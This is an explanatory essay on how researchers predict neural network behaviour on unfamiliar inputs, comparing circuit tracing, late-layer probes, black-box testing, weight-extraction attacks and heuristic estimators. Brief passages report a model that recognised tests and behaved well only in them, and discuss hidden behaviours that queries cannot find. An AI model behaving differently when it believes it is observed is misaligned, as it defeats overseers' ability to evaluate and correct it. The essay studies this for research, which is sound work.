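# Predicting how a neural network behaves on unfamiliar inputs: tracing its early layers, reading its late layers, or testing it from outside

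## The question and the answers given to it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetical operations. The numbers that govern these operations are called parameters or weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance. They start with random values, give the network a simple task, such as guessing the next word of a text, and let a separate algorithm adjust the parameters after every attempt. A large language model goes through trillions of attempts and can have billions or even trillions of parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can repeat the arithmetic exactly, but repeating it does not reveal which rule the model has learnt or where that rule will fail.

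The usual way to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs is to test it on examples that were not used in its training. But two models can do equally well on every test and still differ on inputs that nobody tried. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that behave identically, although one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in practice. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, they trained image classifiers of five designs, varying the depth, the training algorithm and its settings. Classifiers with nearly identical accuracy on familiar training and test images could differ markedly when the researchers transferred them to kinds of object absent from the training set.

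A warning about how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs might come from studying its inputs and outputs, if the analysis is cleverer than a test score. It might come from the last layers, where the network has already computed most of what it will use for its answer. Or it might require tracing the whole computation from the first layer up, which is by far the most laborious method.

### What there is to look at inside a network

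Nearly all current language models are transformers. In outline, a transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. This list, called the token's stream, is updated by each layer of the network in turn. Attention layers carry information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of a later one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token's stream separately, computing intermediate numbers, called neurons, and combining them into a result. Both kinds of layer add their results to the stream, so a later layer receives only the running sum of what came before. At the end, the model converts the last token's stream into a probability for every possible next token.

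To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a neural network must first combine "Michael" and "Jordan" in an early layer, because neither word alone determines the sport. The early layers must then look up the fact that this person plays basketball, and later layers must carry that information to the end of the phrase and turn it into a word. Early (or lower) layers are those nearest the input, and late (or top) layers are those nearest the output. Much of the dispute over methods is about whether researchers need to know how the early layers look up the information, or only what information they retrieve.

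The numbers that a layer produces for an input are its activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, often as a direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher feeds the model many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the "cat direction". If a new text produces (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), the cosine of the angle between this and the cat direction is about 0.99, so the two point almost the same way. A text that produces (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores about 0.10. A simple classifier that detects a property from the activations in this way is called a probe. A real model has thousands of dimensions instead of three, and one set of activations can lie partly along many directions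 at once. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

Models seem to store more features than a layer has neurons, so features share neurons, which is called superposition. This means we can't simply go through the neurons one at a time and write down what each stands for. According to an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the publication that sets out the aims of the programme of tracing circuits in language models, a large language model has millions of neurons and probably far more features. The usual tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites a layer's activations, a list of *N* numbers, as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary of *M* items, where *M* is larger than *N*. If this works well, each dictionary item corresponds to something a person can recognise.

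An SAE is itself trained, though, so inputs can be unfamiliar to it too. Lee and colleagues describe researchers who trained SAEs on the same model with different texts. A refusal feature they had found using chat-formatted text did not carry over when the model read ordinary web pages. Anyone using an SAE to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to check first whether its features still apply to those inputs.

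Probes and SAEs describe what a model represents. A circuit is the part of a network, including its weights, that computes one feature or output from others. Researchers check a proposed circuit with ablations, in which they remove or overwrite a component and see how the output changes. The circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour remains when they overwrite everything outside the circuit, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they overwrite the circuit itself.

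The values used to replace a component's activations matter a good deal. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) reports that his group replaces the activations of each component outside the part being studied with their average over the model's whole pretraining data. He considers this stricter than using an average over sentences from the task, which still contains whatever those sentences have in common and may therefore supply part of what the model needs to do the task.

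An explanation is faithful if interventions of this kind show that it matches how the model computes. Some explanations also identify a causal variable, an internal quantity such as the number of brackets still open. Replacing the value of a causal variable changes the output just as the stated algorithm implies.

Even interventions can make an explanation look better than it is if they are judged by average scores. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, guesses in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 might not change its output much, because the remaining 5% might still get the most common next words roughly right. The same damage might show clearly in the much smaller GPT-2. The percentages are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but the worry is fair, since an average mostly reflects common cases, which are the familiar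 ones.

The study of circuits is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of the mechanisms behind generalisation, meaning how a network handles inputs beyond its training examples. The survey ties understanding a network to being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. By that definition, the field succeeds when it can forecast what a model does with unfamiliar inputs, and a circuit diagram that supports no such forecast falls short, however well it describes the familiar cases.

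### What counts as unfamiliar

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they are of the same kind as the data used to train or test the model, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they are not. The distinction is fairly easy to make for image classifiers. Chou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of OOD data. In the first, the images change but the possible labels stay the same. In the second, which they study, the classes are new. For example, a network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard image set, is then given images from the separate categories of CIFAR-100. The network has no output for the new classes, so researchers usually fit a new linear classifier to the activations of its next-to-last layer and score that classifier. The score measures how useful the network's features are for the new task, which is not quite the same as what the network itself would have answered.

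Unfamiliar inputs are much harder to identify for a large language model. The training data are enormous, and the developers of the leading models do not publish them, so an outsider cannot tell whether an odd-looking puzzle is new to the model or comes from a forum page that appeared many times in its training data. Even if the data were published, "unfamiliar" would be hard to define. Most sentences of any length have never occurred before, so nearly every input is unfamiliar if the word only means that the exact text is new. But if any input of "the same kind as text on the internet" counts as familiar, almost nothing is unfamiliar. The solution is to call an input unfamiliar only when we can state how it differs from the training data, for example because it has a new format, is longer than any training input, or breaks a correlation that held in training. This is also why so much of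 the evidence on prediction concerns small models that researchers train themselves, since they know what the training data contain and can say exactly what is new.

A model can answer correctly on an out-of-distribution input. Extrapolation here means whatever a trained model does on such inputs, right or wrong, and a forecast is successful if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

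### Three things one might predict

"Predicting what the model will do" can mean at least three things, and a method that works for one may be useless for the others.

The most modest goal is to predict how accurate a model will be on a new set of data, or which of several models will be the most accurate. Chou and colleagues look for what they call a marker, a single number computed from the network and its familiar data alone. Their best markers describe the cloud of points that images of one class form in the next-to-last layer, particularly its effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads in ways that matter for classification. Low values went with poor performance on unfamiliar data. The researchers also tested the markers on 20 publicly available network designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights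 were always more accurate on familiar images, but when the older weights scored higher on the markers, they did better on the new data. The markers can therefore help someone choose between two models, though they don't predict how either model will classify a particular image.

Another aim is to predict the answer to one new input, or at least whether that answer will be correct. *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes a way to predict correctness. The experimenters ask the language model further questions about its answer, record the probabilities of its replies, and train a simple linear model on these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right. The prediction applies to a single answer and doesn't explain how the language model reached it.

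The most ambitious aim is to predict which rule the model follows. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a system that translates sentences about doctors from English into Spanish, and so has to pick a grammatical gender. If every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the system may have learnt "masculine if the person is a doctor" or "masculine if the person is male", because both rules fit that data equally well.

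Now suppose 1,000 new sentences, all of which make the person's sex clear: 500 about male doctors, 300 about female doctors and 200 about male nurses. A system that follows the profession rule gets the male doctors right and everyone else wrong, and so scores 50%. One that follows the sex rule scores 100%. Whoever knows the rule can work out the accuracy on any such collection, and the answer to each sentence in it as well. Knowing only that the accuracy is 50%, one could not recover the rule, since a system that picked genders at random would score about the same. (The sentence counts are invented for the illustration.)

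A large model may follow a great many partial rules rather than a single one, with different rules taking over as the input changes. In that case, a rule inferred from one region of inputs will mislead in the next. The parties disagree about how often real models work this way, which is an empirical question, and much of their disagreement about methods follows from this.

### When a prediction is worth having

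The easiest and most accurate way to find out how a model will reply to a prompt is to give it the prompt. No probe or circuit can improve on that, and even in experiments on prediction, the experimenters check their forecasts by running the inputs. Prediction is therefore useful only when the inputs cannot be run, because they are unknown, too many, or not yet possible to produce.

Inputs are unknown when they lie in the future, such as what a model's users will type next year. There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a common size, allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different sequences of only 20 tokens, and no testing programme could cover more than a negligible fraction of them.

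The third, less obvious obstacle is that testers may struggle to write the input they need. The Google DeepMind interpretability team (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at telling a test from real use, and it behaved well in tests. The testers needed an input that would pass for real use but could not readily write one. They instead subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The figure needs some caution because such an intervention can have side effects, and the DeepMind team calls ruling them out a core difficulty. The case is still a fair example of a question about behaviour that the testers could not settle with more prompts.

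For the same reason, "black-box analysis", the study of a model only through its inputs and outputs, covers two rather different activities. A passive analyst has only records of what the model did on familiar inputs, while an active analyst can run the model on any input. In the translation example, the passive analyst cannot tell how the model would translate a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, because all the records are of male doctors. The active analyst can enter such a sentence and read the translation. Arguments that behaviour cannot reveal a model's rule often hold against passive analysis but are much weaker against active analysis.

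Looking inside the network does not by itself help the passive analyst, because internal evidence from familiar inputs can be as ambiguous as the outputs. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron in the translation system that determines whether the output is masculine. In the familiar sentences, the doctors and the men are the same people, so the neuron is active for all of them and could equally be labeled "doctor" or "male". To choose between the labels, someone has to either try a sentence that separates the two or work out from the weights what makes the neuron fire.

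Active analysis is also limited, because somebody must think of the revealing input. An analyst may test for years without finding a confusion between profession and sex that someone who suspected it would find at once. *The limits of black-box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an extreme example: two hypothetical models that behavioural tests could not distinguish from the models those tests are meant to catch. The post acknowledges that neither is realistic. It concludes that a test result supports a prediction only together with assumptions about what sort of thing the model is, and that evaluators ought to state those assumptions, but not that tests are worthless.

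### Four answers

Researchers who accept everything so far still draw four different conclusions about where to look.

The circuits programme aims to trace everything a network computes. Lucius Bushnaq defended this aim in a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023). He wants a description that is simpler than the network but equivalent to its low-level behaviour. He compares the task to working from a record of the transistors in a laptop's processor. In his view, it would be foolish to look for "the Safari transistor"; one should find the mapping from transistors back to program code, and then each program can be understood separately. He would count the work as successful if one could write the model's program by hand, without training. In *Activation space interpretability may be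 doomed* (2025), Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai also argued that studying activations in isolation tends to reveal features of the data instead of the features the model computes with. This argument doesn't require tracing every layer, but it is a reason to study the weights. Bushnaq co-authored a method that splits up the weights directly, which Lee Sharkey discusses in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

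Supporters of this approach admit that much work remains. In 2023 Bushnaq could name only one network, a small one that does modular addition, for which he would concede that someone had probably found the real algorithm. Gao defends full understanding as a goal because outward behaviour often cannot decide between hypotheses, but he says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available tests of an explanation. A commenter on his post raises a harder problem. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, one must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it invalidates the answer, and this requires all the detail that one had hoped to leave out. Anyone who wants a guarantee about unfamiliar inputs must meet the same requirement.

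A second group would study the representations without tracing how the early layers produce them. Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind came to this view after a long attempt to trace how early layers look up facts. They now treat those layers as a black box that turns raw tokens into a useful representation, and would rather study what later layers do with it. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team has since gone further and given up complete reverse-engineering as its aim. It now judges methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks. The team regards tracing as one bet among several that has so far yielded less than they hoped, but does not claim that it is useless or should stop.

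Others rely on the model's behaviour. In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), Buck Shlegeris noted that people's thinking can be studied through experimental psychology as well as neuroscience, and argued that language models should be studied in both ways too. He called for more behavioural work, without asking for work on internals to stop. A commenter on the post suggested testing whether such investigators have learnt anything by having them predict which tasks in a large benchmark a model will manage, before they see any results.

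Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott often appear on this side because of their attack on tracing, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare tracing to forecasting the weather molecule by molecule. They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the rare cases, where the danger lies, and this applies directly to OOD inputs. However, they recommend studying and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons. They therefore agree with the behavioural camp in opposing full tracing, but their alternative is closer to the DeepMind team's.

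The remaining answer is to use the model's internals as signs of which rule it has learnt, whether or not those signs play a causal part in the computation. Chou and colleagues cite an example from language tasks, in which Li, Saphra and colleagues predicted OOD behaviour from attention patterns on familiar inputs. An attention pattern may indicate which rule a model has learnt even if the model would give the same output without it. Chou and colleagues compare such signs to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body handles fats.

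The comparison also shows a limitation of this approach. Doctors knew what a high reading meant because they had followed many patients, and researchers likewise learn what a marker means for neural networks by observing how a collection of models later behaves. The marker can work very well for another model of the same sort. For a model unlike any in the collection, it is an extrapolation to assume that the marker still indicates the same rule, and without a causal account there is little basis for judging in advance whether that assumption will hold.

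## What behaviour, late layers and weights can each reveal in theory

The case for tracing a network from its first layer upwards rests on a short argument:

1. Researchers name a feature after the inputs that activate it.
2. The inputs they have examined are familiar ones.
3. Many different computations would give the same activations on those inputs and different activations elsewhere.
4. Only the computation itself settles what the feature will do elsewhere.

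If all of this is true, a label such as "doctor" or "refusal" only describes past activations, and we can't use it to predict anything about unfamiliar inputs until someone has traced how the network computes the feature. It is easy to prove that many computations give the same results on familiar inputs. The other claims are less certain, and working through a small network by hand shows where they fail.

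### A network that almost squares its input

Many networks are built from one simple function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU: relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with a single number x as its input and four hidden neurons:

f(x) = 0.25·relu(x) + 0.5·relu(x − 0.25) + 0.5·relu(x − 0.5) + 0.5·relu(x − 0.75)

Each neuron stays at zero until x passes its threshold, then adds a constant amount to the slope of f. The slope is 0.25 at first, then 0.75, 1.25 and finally 1.75. As a result, f equals x² exactly at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and differs from it by at most 1/64 in between. No more neurons switch on beyond 0.75, so f stays on the line 1.75x − 0.75. At x = 3 it gives 4.5, where x² is 9. Below zero all four neurons are off, so f stays at 0 while x² increases as x becomes more negative.

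Suppose every familiar input lies between 0 and 1, and four people want to know what the network will do at x = 3.

The passive observer has a long list of inputs and outputs. The curve x² fits the list to within 1/64, so she predicts 9. If her records are dense and exact, she may notice that the graph consists of straight pieces, extend the last one, and predict 4.5. She cannot choose between these predictions from the records alone, because a second network with one more neuron, g(x) = f(x) + 4.5·relu(x − 2), would produce the same records. The new neuron outputs 0 below 2, so f and g agree exactly on every familiar input, but f(3) is 4.5 and g(3) is 9. Changing the weight 4.5 can produce any other output at x = 3.

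The reader of the late layer finds that a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' activations, with weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, tracks x² almost perfectly. He labels this direction "x squared" and also predicts 9. The label is wrong outside the familiar range, but an intervention would not expose the mistake, because the direction does cause the output. If he sets the value along it to 0.36, the network outputs 0.36, as it would if the label were correct.

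The tracer reads the thresholds and weights to work out what happens when all the neurons are on. She predicts 4.5 for f and 9 for g, and she can predict the outputs for any other input without running the network.

The active querier enters 3 and reads the answer, so he is right about that input at once, but his knowledge of other inputs depends on which of them he also queries. If he queries g only at 3, he gets 9 and may conclude that the network squares its input. At 4 he would get 15.25 instead of the 16 that squaring gives, and at 10 he would get 52.75 instead of 100.

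| Who predicts | f(3) | g(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observer who fits a smooth curve | 9 | 9 |
| Passive observer who extends the last straight piece | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reader of the direction labelled "x squared" | 9 | 9 |
| Tracer of the weights | 4.5 | 9 |
| Active querier | 4.5 | 9 |
| *Actual output* | *4.5* | *9* |

The argument for tracing therefore holds against passively observing a network's behaviour and against trusting a label given to its late-layer activity. It fails against testing, because someone who can run the network on the input in question can find out what it does without tracing the computation.

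The claim about how researchers name features is also too strong. They can name a feature after its effects as well as its causes. In the translation system discussed earlier, a direction in the last layer that makes the output masculine will probably do so whenever it is active, including on unfamiliar sentences, because little computation lies between it and the output. Predicting this effect therefore takes little tracing, but predicting when the direction will be active on an unfamiliar sentence involves the early layers.

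The tracer can predict from the weights what a network will do, but she must also know the task to judge whether that behaviour is correct. She knows that f(3) is 4.5, but she can call this an error only if she knows that the designers wanted the network to compute squares. If they had wanted a cautious approximation that grows slowly for large inputs, 4.5 might be a good answer.

### How training narrows the possibilities

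The network g is contrived. Its extra neuron outputs zero on every familiar input, so training could never have adjusted it, and it must be left over from the random starting values. If training rarely produces networks like g, a passive observer who knows how the network was made has a reason to extend the last straight piece.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned this into a theorem in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Every ReLU network of the kind considered here is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any straight line, but this could happen very far out. The theorem gives a rate. As the point t**v** moves away from the origin in any direction **v**, the change in output over a further step of size h approaches β·h, where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β within a distance proportional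 to 1/ε.

The proof covers only two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent to reduce the squared error, in the neural tangent kernel regime. This regime assumes an infinitely wide network, random starting weights of a certain scale, and infinitely small training steps. No real network meets these conditions, and neither does the four-neuron example. But experiments suggest that the pattern holds more widely. Xu and colleagues trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, then fitted straight lines to their outputs outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the networks often became linear close to the edge of the training data.

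These networks will therefore get most curved functions wrong far from their training data. In the experiments, they failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots, but did well on linear functions when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When the researchers restricted some of the input numbers to one sign, or held one of them constant, the errors grew much larger. Xu and colleagues relate this to spurious correlations, such as those in a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts. The translation system whose training data included only male doctors has the same kind of gap.

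This result weakens the case for tracing in one respect. Someone who knows only that a network is a trained ReLU network can predict the shape of its extrapolation without looking inside it, and may get 4.5 from the last few familiar outputs. But such a forecast depends heavily on the network's design. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the function z², two-layer networks could extrapolate quadratics but four-layer ones could not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. Graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, extrapolated well on tasks such as finding shortest paths when the researchers built the right nonlinear step into the architecture.

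The theorem does not cover transformers. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the output is not made of linear pieces. It is also hard to say what a straight line outwards from the origin would mean for a text. So for language models, theory does not currently give the passive observer a rule as definite as "extend the last line".

### Recovering the weights by asking questions

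The active querier can also compare outputs to work out which neurons the network contains. In the four-neuron network, he could enter closely spaced values of x and measure the slope, which changes from 0.25 to 0.75 at x = 0.25. This kink reveals a neuron with its threshold there. The size of the change, 0.5, is the product of the weight into the neuron and the weight out of it. He cannot separate the two weights, because 0.25·relu(2x − 0.5) is the same function as 0.5·relu(x − 0.25), but he doesn't need to separate them to predict the output. Once he has found all the kinks, he knows as much about the function as the tracer did at the start.

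*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extended this idea to networks with many inputs and layers. The inputs at which a neuron switches on or off form a boundary. For a neuron in the first layer, this boundary is a flat surface, and its equation gives the neuron's incoming weights up to a constant factor. The boundary of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, and the sharpness of the bend reveals the weight between the two. The algorithm looks for kinks in the network's output along randomly chosen lines and fits a surface to each. It assigns the surfaces that never bend to the first layer, then moves on to later layers.

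Rolnick and Körding proved that the procedure recovers the weights of almost any such network, up to the order of the neurons within a layer and the scaling just described, provided that the boundaries of connected neurons meet. If they don't meet, a weight may remain unknown. This can happen when the later neuron is always off while the earlier one is on. A small change in the weight between them then has no effect on any output, so predicting the outputs doesn't require its exact value. In practice, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

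Cryptographers have since taken the method much further. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the weights as a cipher's secret key and the queries as messages chosen by an attacker. With about three million queries, and in under an hour, they extracted a 100,000-parameter network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2<sup>−25</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) over the whole range of permitted inputs, including images that look nothing like digits. This bound matters for extrapolation because a copy that only imitated the network on digits could behave very differently from it on other images.

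The running time of that attack grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presents an attack that runs in polynomial time and demonstrates it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Hiding the numerical outputs does not fully protect a network either. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), the attackers saw only the final label for each input and still recovered networks of up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core.

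For ReLU networks, the outputs contain the information that the weights reveal, and the methods differ in how much effort it takes to extract it. This is the best reply to the claim that outputs can never reveal what weights reveal.

Carlini and colleagues assumed, however, that the attacker knows the architecture, can enter any numbers, and receives outputs computed to 64-bit precision. They also wrote that their attack would fail on networks whose activation functions are not piecewise linear. Later researchers have tried to relax these assumptions, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) deals with attackers who do not know the architecture. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), existing techniques also need very accurate measurements, which rounding in finite-precision computation may prevent.

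Scale is the larger problem. Three million queries for 100,000 parameters is about 30 per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need three trillion queries, even if the method worked on transformers. Recovering the weights this way is unnecessary for anyone who already has them, and it still leaves the tracer's task of working out what they compute.

Queries also struggle with behaviour that is rare. Add to the four-neuron network the term

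1000·[relu(x − 5) − 2·relu(x − 5.001) + relu(x − 5.002)]

This term is zero everywhere except between 5 and 5.002, where it rises to 1 and falls back. A query chosen at random between 0 and 10 has one chance in 5,000 of landing on the spike. If 20 inputs must all fall in such windows, the chance is about one in 10<sup>74</sup>. Someone tracing the weights sees three neurons with very large weights and nearly identical thresholds, and knows where to look. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's builder can hide in it a behaviour that no feasible number of queries will find.

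### Two circuits for one behaviour

One difficulty with tracing is that several incompatible circuits may explain the same behaviour. Suppose a larger network computes f in one branch and g in another, and returns whichever result is greater. On familiar inputs the branches agree. A researcher sets the g branch to zero, sees no change in the output, and concludes that the f branch is a sufficient circuit. A colleague sets the f branch to zero and concludes the same about g. Both circuits have passed a standard test, but at x = 3 one researcher predicts 4.5 and the other predicts 9. The network returns 9, but no ablation on familiar inputs could have shown which prediction was right.

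This is usually called non-identifiability in this field, and underdetermination in the philosophy of science. It is a serious problem for partial circuits, which researchers accept because they reproduce a behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. A complete trace, which covers both branches and the comparison between them, gives the right prediction. The example can therefore be read as an argument for completing the trace, but it also means that an incomplete trace may be no more useful than a good probe.

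Some disagreements between explanations are harmless. The four-neuron network also satisfies this equation for every x:

f(x) = 1.75x − 0.75 + 0.25·relu(−x) + 0.5·relu(0.25 − x) + 0.5·relu(0.5 − x) + 0.5·relu(0.75 − x)

On this account, the network starts with its final straight line and corrects it for small inputs, whereas in the original formula it starts from zero and steepens. The first of these descriptions is wrong about the neurons, which switch on above their thresholds and not below them, but it still predicts every output correctly. Differences between two explanations therefore don't matter for prediction, as long as the explanations also agree on the unfamiliar inputs.

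### When running the network is the shortest prediction

A deeper objection is that even a complete and correct trace might not help. *The limited upside of interpretability* bases this objection on computational irreducibility, a property of systems whose future state nobody can work out faster than the system itself reaches it. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists can often explain how an invasive species spread only after it has done so. The paper argues that advanced AI systems acting in complex environments will plausibly resemble ecosystems in this respect. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is to run it in the same environment, even for someone who understands its internals.

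The author supports the claim by analogy with biology but does not prove it for neural networks. The author also accepts that coarse models can make reliable but limited forecasts, as the gas laws predict pressure without tracking individual molecules.

A commenter on the post built on this concession. Without running the chess program AlphaZero, nobody can say which moves it will make, but someone who knows roughly how it works can say that it will win. Likewise, researchers might discover that a system checks whether it is in a test environment and behaves differently depending on the result. They still could not predict each of its future actions, but they would have learnt something important about them. The author agreed that detailed predictions were out of reach and remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse ones.

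The commenter's point seems right insofar as people usually want only a coarse forecast. "Beyond 0.75 the output is a straight line" covers infinitely many inputs in a few words. Irreducibility rules out such summaries only if the network has no regularities of this kind on the inputs that matter. Some computations are like that, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, which are designed so that nobody can find a pattern in their outputs. Whether trained networks contain much computation of this sort is unknown.

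### Heuristic arguments

There may be a method between exact prediction, which can take too much computation, and sampling, which can miss rare events. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory group, has been looking for one since 2022 and calls its approach heuristic arguments.

A proof would be the most secure kind of forecast about a network, and researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center explains why it does not expect this to work for large networks. A proof must allow for every way the parts of the network might interact, even by accident, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is worthless. For example, if one neuron detects curves and passes its signal to another, a proof must rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal.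 Proving that a pattern is absent is notoriously hard. Mathematicians have not managed to prove that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though hardly anyone doubts it.

A heuristic argument makes the opposite default assumption, that parts of a calculation are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a relation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) stated this as a rule that, without specific information about how X and Y are correlated, one should estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y]. The result is a best guess that can be revised when someone finds more structure.

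*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how new information changes an estimate, using the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no further information, each of the 20 digits could be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the true value, 78. A *heuristic estimator* would take any mathematical expression, including the average output of a neural network, along with a set of arguments, and return the estimate that those arguments support.

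The four-neuron network shows how this differs from sampling. Suppose x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and we want the average output. A sampler would run the network on random inputs and take the mean. We can also calculate the average from the weights, because the average of relu(x − a) over this range is (10 − a)²/20. Adding up the four terms gives about 8.02 without running the network. The same calculation would include the contribution of the narrow spike at 5.001, which a thousand random samples would miss about four times in five. With one hidden layer the answer is exact. In deeper networks the neurons' activations are correlated in complicated ways, and we must choose which correlations to track and which to presume absent.

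The potential gain is greatest for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an alarm that goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get 10<sup>−18</sup>, whereas estimating it by sampling the alarm directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples. A person can understand the structure in this example, but ARC does not expect that in general. It allows the explanation to be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it rather than a person.

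An estimator of this kind does not generalise from examples alone. Suppose a network takes n binary digits, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. The estimator returns 100/2<sup>n</sup>, keeping its estimate of 0 for the other inputs because no structural argument links them to those 100. The passive observer faces the same problem. If the network does always output 1, the estimate is badly wrong until somebody supplies an explanation. ARC conjectures that for every network there is an explanation of roughly the network's own size that lets an estimator match the accuracy of sampling for the same computing time, on average over a range of questions.

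So far the group has evidence for the easiest case, networks with random, untrained weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of such networks by tracking the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For rare outputs, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability when that probability was 100 times too small to detect by sampling with similar computation. On actual hardware the method was often slower than sampling, since the researchers had made no serious attempt to optimise it.

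The method does not yet work on trained networks. It relies on the activations of a random network being close to a bell-shaped distribution, and training creates correlations that the method leaves out. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports a separate attempt to estimate how often small trained transformers would pick a particular unlikely token. Methods that extrapolate from the activations did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, an improved form of querying that runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare token more likely, did best.

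In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says the programme can succeed only if two things are true. Every regularity in a computation must have an explanation, which he considers very likely, and finding that explanation must not be much harder than training the network was, which he thinks is less likely than not. If both hold, an explanation of why a model is accurate on its training data would also show which changes in the inputs would make it fail. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant.

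## Predicting from inputs and outputs alone

Today, people who need to predict how a trained network will behave mostly run it and look at its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on how outsiders should audit AI systems, reports that recent audits of the leading systems relied primarily on queries and outputs. How well such evidence predicts behavior on untested inputs is partly a statistical question, which researchers have studied on thousands of models.

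### The case for testing

Testing is easier to scale than tracing, because a tester who asks twice as many questions needs twice as much computing but doesn't have to understand twice as many circuits. The tester can also put the same questions to a much larger model. Testing doesn't rely on a theory of the model's internals, so a mistaken theory can't make the results wrong. In the discussion under *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, Shlegeris gave an example of the questions he had in mind: how much less reliably does a model repeat a name it read 100 tokens ago than one it read 50 tokens ago? Anyone can check the answer, and it suggests how reliably the model will repeat a name it read 200 tokens ago.

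A test also covers the whole system. In the earlier two-branch example, each researcher had a circuit that passed its ablation test, but one researcher predicted 4.5 at x = 3, where the network returns 9. A single query would have corrected the mistake, because the output depends on every branch, including any that nobody has found.

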